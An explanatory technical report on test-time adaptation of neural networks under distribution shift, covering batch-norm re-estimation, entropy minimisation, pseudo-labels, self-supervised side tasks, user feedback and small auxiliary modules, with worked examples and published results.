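# Test-time adaptation of neural networks with small auxiliary networks, and how reliable it makes them on unseen data

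## Why trained networks fail on new data, and what adapting them in use means

Test-time adaptation is a group of machine learning methods that change a deployed model's behaviour using the inputs it receives, normally without labels (the correct answers for those inputs). These methods exist because neural networks lose accuracy when the data they process in use (the target data) differ from their training data (the source data). A difference between the statistical distributions of the two is called distribution shift.

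Performance can drop sharply on new data. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classification, describes a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. It scored 97.9% on images from that collection and 79.5% on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases there, but it correctly cleared only 59.4% of the patients without pneumonia. A skin cancer model trained on images from Vienna detected 45.2% of melanomas there, which was already poor, and 18.6% in Barcelona. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies, and performance fell on outside data in all of them, but in one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, which most hospitals could accept.

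### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its label y can be factored in two ways. One is p(x) · p(y | x), how common the input is times how likely the label is given that input. The other is p(y) · p(x | y), how common the label is times how likely the input is given that label. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Blur, bad weather and a new scanner can also cause covariate shift, which is the kind of shift that most work on test-time adaptation targets.

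In label shift, classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients because an outbreak has made pneumonia more common, though it looks the same on an X-ray. The true rate is probably above 5%, because the model is still biased toward the August rate when an image is ambiguous.

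In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. The COVID-19 pandemic caused concept shift for hospital census models, which forecast how many patients a hospital will hold. According to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, admissions shifted towards high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away, and the relation between the models' inputs and the outcome no longer held.

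A method that has only unlabelled inputs can detect some of these kinds of shift more easily than others. A change in p(x) is directly visible in the inputs. Label shift affects the predictions, and Lipton and colleagues proved that one can recover the new class rates from them if p(x | y) is fixed, the source data contain every class, and the classifier's typical confusions between classes are known and distinct enough to invert. Concept shift can happen without changing the distribution of inputs, and then nothing computed from the inputs will reveal it. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes it as hard to identify and even harder to mitigate. Test-time adaptation without labels can do very little about it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that real shifts are often mixtures of these kinds.

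### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers u from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds an offset b and applies a simple function g to the result: z = g(Wu + b). A common choice of g keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers an input produces as it passes through the layers, so they differ from input to input. Running an input through all the layers to get an output is called a forward pass. For a classifier, the output is a probability for each class.

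Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a small group of examples called a batch.

Each layer's weights are fitted to the range of activations that the earlier layers produced during training. If the inputs change, the activations can leave that range, and later layers then receive values they can't process well.

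Most image networks of the past decade contain a layer that deals with ranges explicitly. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each activation x, the layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch, then rescales:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, followed by y = γx̂ + β.

A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The learned scale γ and shift β let the network restore whatever range suits the next layer. In use, Ioffe and Szegedy switched to a mean and variance stored from training, because they wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image, not on the others in its batch. This assumes that the training statistics still apply.

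### A worked example: darkened images

Suppose an activation had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, with γ = 1 and β = 0 for simplicity. On darkened images, the same activation has mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Normalizing with the stored statistics subtracts 0 and divides by 1, which leaves the activation unchanged. Normalizing with statistics re-estimated on the darkened batch subtracts −1.5 and divides by 0.5, which restores mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

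| Activation on the normal image | On the same image, darkened | After stored statistics (0 and 1) | After re-estimated statistics (−1.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Suppose the next step turns negative numbers into zero. On normal images, about half the values passed through. With the stored statistics, a value from a darkened image passes only if it lies at least three standard deviations above average. For a bell curve, that happens about once in 740 images, so the activation is almost always zero. Re-estimating the statistics restores every original value.

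The recovery is exact because darkening halved every value here and subtracted 1.5. Re-estimation removes any shift that only moves and rescales each activation separately, as Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. Real corruptions also change activations in other ways, which re-estimation doesn't remove. Still, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that re-estimation helped all 25 image models they tried, so a good part of the damage does seem to be this simple kind of shift. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, also got good results on artificial corruptions, but weaker ones on more natural shifts.

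Re-estimation can also do harm when the lighting has not changed. Suppose the batch happens to contain only cats, and this activation is normally low for cats, with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. These values match the darkened case, so the activation alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Re-estimation shifts the cats' mean to 0 and erases the evidence that they are cats. Vianna and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. After re-estimation on a batch drawn from a single class, the network did very badly on that class. In their medical example, both the equipment and the class proportions changed: they trained on liver ultrasound images from one hospital, 84% of them showing fatty liver, and tested on images from another institution with a different machine, where the share was 69%. To address the problem, they re-estimate only those activations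 that respond weakly to class, and fewer of them in the later layers.

A small batch causes a different difficulty, since a mean over three images is mostly noise. Schneider and colleagues mix the stored and the new statistics, counting the stored ones as if they came from N images and the new ones as coming from the n images in the batch:

μ = (N · μ_source + n · μ_target) / (N + n), and likewise for the variance.

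With N = 16 and a batch of 8 darkened images, the mean becomes −0.5 and the variance 0.75, so the correction goes a third of the way. Schneider and colleagues found that without mixing, re-estimation needed about 8 images to beat the unadapted network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With N = 16, even one image helped, because in image networks the layer pools its statistics over all positions in the picture, so a single image supplies many values.

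### Adaptation in use and its alternatives

Developers can also try to prepare for shifts by training on more varied data or on deliberately altered copies of it. This is the common practice, and broader data does help. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, for example, re-estimating the statistics no longer improved networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. But developers have to guess which shifts will occur, and *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) observes that robustness gained by training on one shift, such as one type of noise, often fails to transfer to another. Very large general-purpose models still make unacceptable errors under shift, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

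Fine-tuning continues training on labelled target data. It is the obvious choice when labels are available, but there are no labelled foggy images at the moment a camera fogs up. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs no target labels. It trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together before deployment, and the resulting model suits only the target that the developers collected in advance.

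Re-estimating normalisation statistics began as a domain adaptation technique. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) noticed that a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which of two image collections a batch came from, using only the batch's means and variances inside the network. They conjectured that the weights hold knowledge about labels and the normalisation statistics hold knowledge about the domain, so a network could adapt by replacing only the statistics. Their procedure computed the new statistics over all the target images. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues each re-estimated the statistics while the network was in use. Nado and colleagues pointed out that servers already group inputs into batches to use their hardware efficiently, which leaves a few milliseconds to compute the batch's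 statistics before predicting.

Test-time training goes back to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They took gradient steps on each incoming image, using a side task that needs no human labels, but they had to build that task into the original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, dropped this requirement and adjusted an off-the-shelf network so that its predictions became more confident. In their setting, which they called fully test-time adaptation, the method has only the trained model and the unlabelled target data. A company might ship a model without its training data for privacy, bandwidth or profit, and reprocessing those data in use might take too much computation.

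Adapting a network without its source data can work much worse than adapting with it. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method that used both datasets lowered it to 38.7%.

### One input or a batch, reset or carry on

A deployed method needs two settings that are easy to confuse. The first is how much data each update uses. A single input allows an immediate response but contains little information about the new distribution, as Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. Sun and colleagues addressed this by building a batch from randomly cropped and flipped copies of the one image. A batch of different images gives steadier estimates if the images share the same shift and the classes are not too unbalanced.

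The other setting is how long an update lasts. In episodic adaptation the model returns to its original state after each input or batch, so a bad update can spoil only the predictions for that input or batch. In online adaptation each update starts from the result of the previous one, so mistakes carry forward. Sun and colleagues assumed that the inputs come from one distribution or from a smoothly changing one. They tested both kinds of adaptation, and the online version did considerably better on many corruptions because it could draw on all earlier inputs.

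Whether to reset after every batch depends partly on the method. By default, Tent predicts first and takes its gradient step afterwards to save computation, so the step can't help until the next batch. Resetting after every batch would discard each step before it affected any predictions.

Papers use the word "episodic" differently. *Tempora* (2026) calls an evaluation episodic if the model resets between types of corruption, which may be thousands of images apart, while *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses the word only for adaptation to one input at a time. In this report, "episodic" means that the model resets after each input or batch.

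### Small networks attached to large ones

Updating all the weights gives the most freedom, but Wang and colleagues argue that it can make the model diverge from what it learned, because in fully test-time adaptation the weights are the only remaining record of the source data. Their method, Tent, therefore updates only the scales γ and shifts β in the normalisation layers, which are under 1% of the parameters.

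Adapting with an auxiliary network is more cautious still. An auxiliary network is a small network added to the large trained one, called the main network. The small network makes the adjustment while the main network stays wholly or mostly frozen. Deleting or resetting the small network then undoes the adaptation, and storing a separate adaptation for each hospital or camera takes little memory. But a small network may be unable to represent the correction that a large shift needs.

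There are three ways to attach a small auxiliary network, and the darkened images can illustrate them. With the stored statistics, the activation came out at half its correct value minus 1.5, so doubling it and adding 3 corrects it exactly.

An auxiliary network inside the main network sits between two of its layers. It might start with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, which leave the activation unchanged, and gradient steps taken in use would have to move the scale towards 2 and the shift towards 3.

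An auxiliary network placed beside the main network changes the main network's inputs or outputs, for instance by correcting the final class probabilities, but does not directly change its internal activations. If it changes only the outputs, its operator needs no access to the main network's internals, which matters when another company owns the main network.

A controller is an auxiliary network that developers train before deployment, on many examples of shifts, to output adjustments to the main network in one forward pass. Given a dark batch, it would output the 2 and the 3 directly. Because it takes no gradient steps in use, it avoids the memory they require, which can be large even when few parameters change. Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 megabytes for Tent on a mid-sized image model, against 832 for running the model alone. But a controller can only be trained on shifts that someone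 thought of beforehand, so it brings back some of the guesswork of training for robustness in advance.

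## The signals that stand in for labels

A deployed network has no labels from which to compute its training loss, so a method that takes gradient steps at test time needs a substitute, called the adaptation signal, computed from the inputs, the network's own predictions or an outside source. Lowering this signal is usually easy, but it is hard to find one whose decrease also reduces the true error.

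### Confidence

A classifier's last layer gives one raw score per class. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, minimises the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c.

A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.6 · 0.51 + 0.3 · 1.20 + 0.1 · 2.30 ≈ 0.90 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). With three classes, entropy is highest, at 1.10 nats, when the probability is spread evenly, and is 0 when one class has all of it.

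The gradient of H with respect to the score of class c is −p_c (log p_c + H). A gradient step therefore raises the score of any class whose probability exceeds e^(−H), here 0.41, and lowers the others. A step of size 1 adds 0.23 to the first score and subtracts 0.09 and 0.14 from the other two. The prediction becomes (0.68, 0.24, 0.08), with an entropy of 0.81. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so the step is the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

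| Prediction before | Prediction after one step | True class | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) | first | rises from 0.60 to 0.68 |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) | second | falls from 0.30 to 0.24 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.93, 0.055, 0.015) | second | falls from 0.08 to 0.055 |

The last row is a confident mistake, and the step makes it more confident.

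The example changes the scores directly, whereas Tent changes them by adjusting the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, after re-estimating those layers' statistics on the batch. A single prediction can be sharpened trivially by putting all the probability on the class already on top. This is harder to do in Tent because all the images in a batch share the same few parameters, so one adjustment has to sharpen many different predictions.

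The usual argument for minimizing entropy is that classes form clusters with few examples in between. If a decision boundary runs through a cluster, the network is unsure about many of the images there, and the boundary is probably in the wrong place. Making the predictions more confident pushes the boundary towards a gap between clusters. Wang and colleagues also had direct evidence from CIFAR-100-C, one of several benchmarks that apply 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to standard test images at five levels of severity. Predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and entropy rose as the corruption got worse.

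On CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity, the unadapted network got 40.8% of the images wrong. Re-estimating the statistics brought most of the improvement, cutting the error to 17.3%. Tent, which also minimizes entropy, reached 14.3%. On the larger ImageNet-C, minimizing entropy helped more, lowering the error from 49.9% with re-estimation alone to 44.0%.

Wang and colleagues also compared changes in entropy and true loss across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C. Both fell in most cases, but the rank correlation between the changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy is a poor guide to how much the network improved. Tent gave no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets whose makers repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers do worse on these images even though they have no added blur or noise for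 Tent to correct.

Entropy minimisation assumes that the network is still reasonably well calibrated on the new data, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Niu and colleagues describe several attempts to rely less on this assumption. EATA skips updates on predictions that look unreliable, and other methods add a term that favours varied predictions across the batch. Repeated sharpening can end in collapse, where the network gives the same few answers whatever the input, sometimes even with these measures.

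### Agreement across altered copies

A photo of a dog still shows a dog after it is slightly cropped or recoloured. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses this fact to get a training signal from a single image. It makes randomly altered copies of the image, runs them through the network, and averages the predicted probabilities. It then takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters to lower the entropy of that average, and predicts on the original image. It restores the original parameters before the next image.

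MEMO averages the predictions before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose there are two classes, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy of the input and (0.1, 0.9) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so minimising the average of the entropies would correct little. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes. MEMO can lower this only by making the network give both copies the same confident answer.

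Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of MEMO's signal separately on CIFAR-10-C. Rewarding only agreement cut the error from 22.5% to 20.0%, and so did rewarding only confidence. MEMO, which combines the two, did slightly better at 19.6%.

MEMO assumes that altering an image leaves its correct label unchanged, which depends on the task. Turning a photo of a cup upside down doesn't change its label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. MEMO also assumes that the network won't make the same mistake on every altered copy. If the network classifies every copy of a wolf photo as a husky, MEMO makes it more confident in that wrong label.

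Whether one image or a batch is the better source of information depends on the shift. On ImageNet-C, where a whole batch has the same corruption, Tent's online version did far better than MEMO on a standard network. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photos on which popular classifiers do badly, and these photos share no defect that could be detected from a batch. On this dataset, with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), Tent raised the error from 73.9% to 82.1%, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8%. Averaging the predictions over the copies without updating the network did slightly better, at 68.9%, though on most other tests the update improved on averaging alone.

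MEMO is slow, taking 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies, compared with 0.03 seconds for re-estimating the statistics from the one image. With 4 copies it took 0.10 seconds and kept much of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate instead of resetting the network, it tended to give the same answer every time.

### Predictions as labels

An older idea is to treat the network's predictions as correct and continue training on them. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes a loop of receiving unlabelled inputs, constructing pseudo-labels for them, and taking a gradient step on the resulting loss. A hard pseudo-label puts all the probability on the top class, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0, 0). Methods that use hard pseudo-labels usually ignore predictions below some confidence threshold. A soft pseudo-label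 keeps the probabilities as they are.

With soft labels, the method is equivalent to Tent. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is −Σ y_c log p_c, where y is the label and p is the prediction. Replacing y with p gives −Σ p_c log p_c, the entropy that Tent minimizes. This holds only if the label changes with the prediction. If the label were fixed at the current prediction, say (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient would be zero because the two would already match.

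In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for a better signal by training a small neural network to produce one. The network took the classifier's scores and returned a number, and the classifier took a step to lower that number. They trained the network on labelled corrupted images so that these steps would lower the classifier's true loss. The network could have represented almost any function of the scores, but it learned one very close to entropy, with the scores divided by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. On CIFAR-10-C, the learned signal gave an error of 12.35% and the formula fitted to it gave 12.32%, compared with 13.14% for Tent.

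This held for different architectures, but not for a classifier trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. In that case the search produced something like a negative squared norm of the scores.

Goyal and colleagues explained both results with one derivation. Many training losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − y · h,

where h is the list of scores and y the label. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(h_c). For squared error, f(h) = ½‖h‖², up to a term that doesn't depend on h.

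1. A large network trained for long enough comes close to the lowest possible loss on each training example. At that minimum the gradient with respect to h is zero, so ∇f(h) = y. The label can then be read off from the scores.
2. Substituting ∇f(h) for y gives a loss that needs no label: f(h) − ∇f(h) · h.
3. For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the softmax of h, and the expression simplifies to the entropy. For squared error, ∇f(h) is h itself, and the expression becomes −½‖h‖².

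The right signal depends on how the network was trained. When Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with PolyLoss, a variant of cross-entropy, the error on CIFAR-100-C was 36.8% with the signal from their recipe and 38.2% with entropy.

The weak point is step 1, which holds for the training data but not necessarily for new data. Goyal and colleagues assume that the trained parameters also approximate the best ones for the new data reasonably well. This is roughly the same as assuming the network is still mostly right, and that assumption fails under a large shift. They leave open which real shifts self-training helps with.

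The temperature also mattered a lot. Without it, entropy minimisation had an error of 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C, and a batch version of MEMO, a newer method, had 38.5%. With a temperature tuned for each, entropy minimisation reached 36.1% and MEMO 37.4%, so MEMO lost its advantage. But Goyal and colleagues tuned the temperature on labelled images with other corruptions, and a hospital with a new scanner and no labels would have to guess it.

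### Side tasks

The signals so far all start from the network's predictions, which the shift has made less reliable. A self-supervised task avoids this problem by taking its labels from the input itself. In test-time training, Sun and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The correct angle is known because the method applied the rotation.

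The network is Y-shaped, with shared early layers that split into a branch for recognising objects and a branch for predicting the rotation. Before deployment, Sun and colleagues trained the whole network on the sum of the two losses. In use, the method updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss for the incoming image. The object branch then makes its prediction from the changed features.

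Rotation prediction helped even on CIFAR-10.1, where Tent gained nothing, and cut the error from 16.7% to 15.9%. On video frames, it raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, which revealed the angle. Without the margins, the task could be too hard, because a plane in an empty sky often looks equally plausible in any orientation. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* reports that rotation prediction lowered accuracy on classes that people usually photograph from above, where any angle looks normal.

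TTT-MAE replaces rotation prediction with image reconstruction. It cuts the image into patches, hides 75% of them at random, and has the network reconstruct the missing ones. The loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed and actual pixels. The network trains on one image for 20 steps, with a new random set of patches hidden at each step, then classifies the whole image and returns to its original weights. Neighbouring parts of almost any natural image are related, so the task is rarely trivial or impossible.

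Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 30.5% under the most severe noise and from 49.7% to 63.0% on pixelated images. The gains were small on a more natural shift, where a classifier trained on yearbook photos from one period improved by 0.2 to 1.2 points on photos from later ones.

Besides learning the side task before deployment, the network must base the main task on features that survive further training on the side task. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* first tried the usual way to build a classifier on a pretrained network, which is to continue training all of it on the labels. This gave a better starting point on many corruptions but worked poorly with adaptation, because the network came to rely on features useful only for recognition, and the reconstruction steps then destroyed them. Training only a new classification part on top of the unchanged pretrained network avoided the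 problem.

For video, *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) replaces reconstructing the current frame with predicting the next one, which serves as the label once it arrives.

### When lowering the signal lowers the error

A side task can also do harm. Learning to predict rotations changes the shared layers, and the change may not help object recognition. Sun and colleagues showed that it does help when the gradients of the side loss and the main loss have a positive inner product. Each gradient has one number per shared weight, and the inner product is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A positive value means the two gradients point broadly the same way, so a small gradient step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

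The toy model has a shared weight matrix A, a main prediction v · Ax and a side prediction w · Ax, both with squared error. The inner product of the two losses' gradients with respect to A is positive when both predictions err in the same direction (both too high, say) and v · w > 0, meaning that the two tasks use the shared features in a similar way.

The general theorem covers one gradient step on one input. It assumes that:

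- the main loss is differentiable, convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, so that its gradient changes at no more than some rate β as the weights move;
- neither gradient is ever longer than some bound G;
- the inner product of the gradients exceeds some positive number ε;
- the step has the fixed size η = ε / (βG²).

Then the main loss after the step is strictly lower. The reason fits in one line. For a smooth loss, a step of size η along the side gradient changes the main loss by at most

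−η · (inner product) + ½ β η² G².

The first term is below −ηε, and with the chosen η the total is below −ε² / (2βG²), which is negative.

Deep networks violate these assumptions in several ways. Their losses are not convex, although the line above requires only smoothness. Layers that set negative numbers to zero have kinks, so the losses are not strictly smooth either, and gradients can grow without limit as the weights grow. Nobody knows β, G or ε for a real network. Sun and colleagues used the step size from the end of training and took ten steps, but the gradients may no longer agree after the first. Most importantly, the main gradient depends on the true label, so a deployed system cannot check the condition.

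Sun and colleagues had labels in their experiments, so they could check the condition. They measured the average inner product on 75 test sets, one for each corruption and severity, and compared it with the improvement from adaptation. The correlation was 0.93 when the network reset after every image and 0.89 when updates carried over. The condition therefore predicts quite well which corruptions test-time training helps with, even in a network that breaks the theorem's assumptions. Because these are averages, we can't use them to identify the individual images it will harm.

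*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* calls this explanation "intuitive but shallow", because it replaces one unknown, the new data, with another, a side task that happens to have the right gradients. The paper instead gives a theorem about reconstruction in a much simpler setting. The model is linear, the label depends on the single direction in which the training data vary most, all other directions vary equally, and the corruption is an unknown rotation or reflection of the data. The fixed model uses the direction computed from the training data. The adapted model mixes a share α of the new input into its description of the training data and recomputes the direction. With α = 0 it ignores the new input, and with α = 1 it relies only on that one noisy example. The theorem states that some α above 0 gives a lower expected error than α = 0, but it does not give the value. The paper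 also acknowledges that reconstruction may not produce useful features for every task or shift.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Lu and Nemati (2025) use information theory to show that the lowest achievable error on a yes-or-no task is at most half the uncertainty that remains about the main label once the side label is known. They conclude that the side task should be closely tied to the main one. In hospital records, they hide and reconstruct the measurements that matter most for predicting the need for ventilation more often than the others. That is sensible, but the bound is loose. A randomly chosen rotation contains no information about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, so the bound is 50% when the two classes are equally common. Yet rotation prediction helped Sun and colleagues.

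Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Network Adaptation*, compared signals directly. Their network estimates depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image. They gave it images with defocus blur, as from a badly focused lens, and adapted it by gradient steps on three signals in turn:

- the entropy of the network's predictions;
- the error on a side task, predicting the edges in the image;
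- the difference between the predicted depths and a small number of measured ones.

The measurements came from structure from motion, a technique that matches points across several photos of a scene and computes where they lie in space. These measurements are noisy and cover only a few points per image.

All three signals fell during adaptation, but the true depth error fell only when the signal was the measured depths. Someone who watched only the entropy or the edge error would have concluded that adaptation was succeeding. Yeo and colleagues call this failing silently. They repeated the runs with different step sizes, so an unlucky setting is not a likely explanation. This is one task and one corruption, and entropy clearly does help on many classification benchmarks, but the result shows that a signal can fall when the error does not.

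The measured depths worked because they are rough, partial values of the quantity the network predicts, but someone or something must supply them. Structure from motion needs several views of the same scene, so it can work for a moving robot but not for a single X-ray. For other tasks, Yeo and colleagues used a few clicks marking which object a pixel belongs to, or a coarse label such as "animal" instead of an exact breed. When no person was available to give these, they retrieved similar training images and took approximate labels from them. They also found that adapting with a controller trained beforehand was less sensitive to a poor signal than adapting with gradient steps.

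### Answers from users

Users can often tell whether a system's answer was right, even if they wouldn't take the time to supply the correct one. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people took 11.7 seconds per image to choose among 50 classes, with 12.7% errors, and 1.6 seconds to make a yes-or-no comparison, with 0.8% errors.

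The BiTTA method has a user check whether the network's predictions are correct for 3 images in every batch of 64. To choose them, it runs each image through the network several times with randomly selected units switched off (dropout) and averages the predictions. It picks the 3 images for which this average gives the least support to the class the network predicted. The reward is +1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and the gradient step raises or lowers the probability of the predicted class accordingly.

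If a model predicts class probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the user says the prediction is wrong, a step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities to (0.44, 0.44, 0.12). Entropy minimisation would have changed them to (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). But the user's answer doesn't identify the correct class, and most of the probability taken from the rejected class goes to the runner-up.

For the other images, BiTTA compares the network's ordinary prediction with the prediction from the dropout average. If they agree, it treats the prediction as correct and reinforces it, as in pseudo-labelling. If they disagree, it leaves the image out.

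On CIFAR-10-C, BiTTA reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the unadapted network and 78.4% for re-estimated statistics alone. Using only the users' answers gave 58.9%, and using only the agreement rule gave 82.6%. Three answers per batch are therefore far too few to adapt the network on their own, but they add almost five points to the accuracy of the agreement rule, whose signal comes from the network itself.

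Lee and colleagues used the dataset's labels to simulate the users, who never made mistakes in the main experiments. In a separate test, the researchers flipped some of the users' answers at random. BiTTA remained more accurate than a rival method that leaves most unlabelled images unused, because the many unlabelled images BiTTA uses reduced the effect of the wrong answers.

BiTTA queries the images on which the network is least confident, so it rarely queries a prediction like (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). If that prediction is wrong and the dropout average gives the same answer, the agreement rule reinforces the mistake, as Tent does. Querying a few random images would catch some of these mistakes but use some queries on predictions that were already right.

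## Small modules inserted in a frozen network and trained in use

The signal that guides adaptation at test time is often wrong. Training only a small module inserted in a frozen network limits the damage, because a wrong gradient step can change only a few weights.

Adapting only a small number of weights can still make a network much less accurate. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on foggy images from 65.7% to 2.7%, even though it adjusted only the normalisation layers.

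The second reason for small modules is memory. Here the number of weights turns out to matter much less than where they are.

### Why activations take most of the memory

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers. Take a layer z = Wu + b, and suppose we already know the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The layer then needs two results:

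- the gradient for u, which is the gradient for z multiplied by W, and which the layer before needs in order to continue;
- the gradient for W, which is the gradient for z multiplied by u, and which the update needs.

If a layer computes z = Wu with a single weight W = 2, an activation u = 3 and a gradient of 0.5 for z, the gradient for u is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the gradient for W is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Apart from the gradient for z, the first calculation uses only the weight, which is in memory anyway. The second uses the activation, which the device must have kept since the forward pass. A frozen layer skips the second calculation, so the device can discard its activations.

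*FoCTTA* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the memory for a step as roughly the size of the weights plus, for each layer that trains, the size of its activations for one image times the batch size.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 × 3 filters, and activations at 32 × 32 positions, one layer has 3 · 3 · 64 · 64 = 36,864 weights and takes in 32 · 32 · 64 = 65,536 activations per image. At 4 bytes per number, the weights of ten such layers take 1.5 megabytes in total, while the activations for a batch of 64 images take 17 megabytes per layer.

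| What trains | Numbers that change | Activations to keep |
|---|---|---|
| All ten layers | 368,640 | 168 MB |
| Scales and shifts of ten normalisation layers | 1,280 | 168 MB |
| One layer | 36,864 | 17 MB |

Updating only the scales and shifts, as Tent does, cuts the number of changing parameters by a factor of almost 300 but saves no activation memory, because the gradient for a scale depends on the activation it multiplies. The gradient for a shift is the gradient for the output z, so a method that trained only shifts could discard the activations.

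A smaller batch also saves memory. With one image, training all ten layers would need 2.6 megabytes of activations. But batch normalisation works badly on tiny batches, so it is hard to save memory this way in methods that rely on it.

### EcoTTA

*EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces modules for phones and other devices with little memory. It divides the main network into four or five consecutive parts and attaches a small "meta network" to each. Each meta network has a batch normalisation layer that rescales the activations before they enter the frozen part, and a small convolutional block that runs in parallel with the frozen part and adds its output to that part's output.

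The meta networks first train on labelled source data while the main network stays frozen, for ten passes through the CIFAR images or three through ImageNet. In use, gradient steps update them to lower the entropy of the predictions. These updates leave out images whose predictions have entropy above 0.4 · ln C (0.92 nats for ten classes), where C is the number of classes.

A second term in the loss keeps the modules from drifting:

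loss = entropy + 0.5 · Σ |x̃_k − x_k|, summed over the parts k.

Here x_k is the output of the frozen part, x̃_k is the output after the module's correction, and the bars stand for the average absolute difference. Suppose a change would lower the entropy by 0.1 but move one output 0.4 further from the frozen one. The second term then rises by 0.2 and the total loss by 0.1, so gradient steps will not lead toward that change. The rule needs no stored copy of the original model, because the frozen parts compute x_k anyway.

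The rule has a large effect, even though the modules are small. Song and colleagues also tried a standard adapter, a small module after each block of the main network, trained on entropy alone. On CIFAR-100-C it got 73.3% of the images wrong, worse than the unadapted network's 69.7%. With the rule added, the same adapter got 42.5% wrong. EcoTTA's modules with the rule got 36.4% wrong. After ten rounds through all the corruptions, their error was 36.3%, while Tent's had risen to 99.0%.

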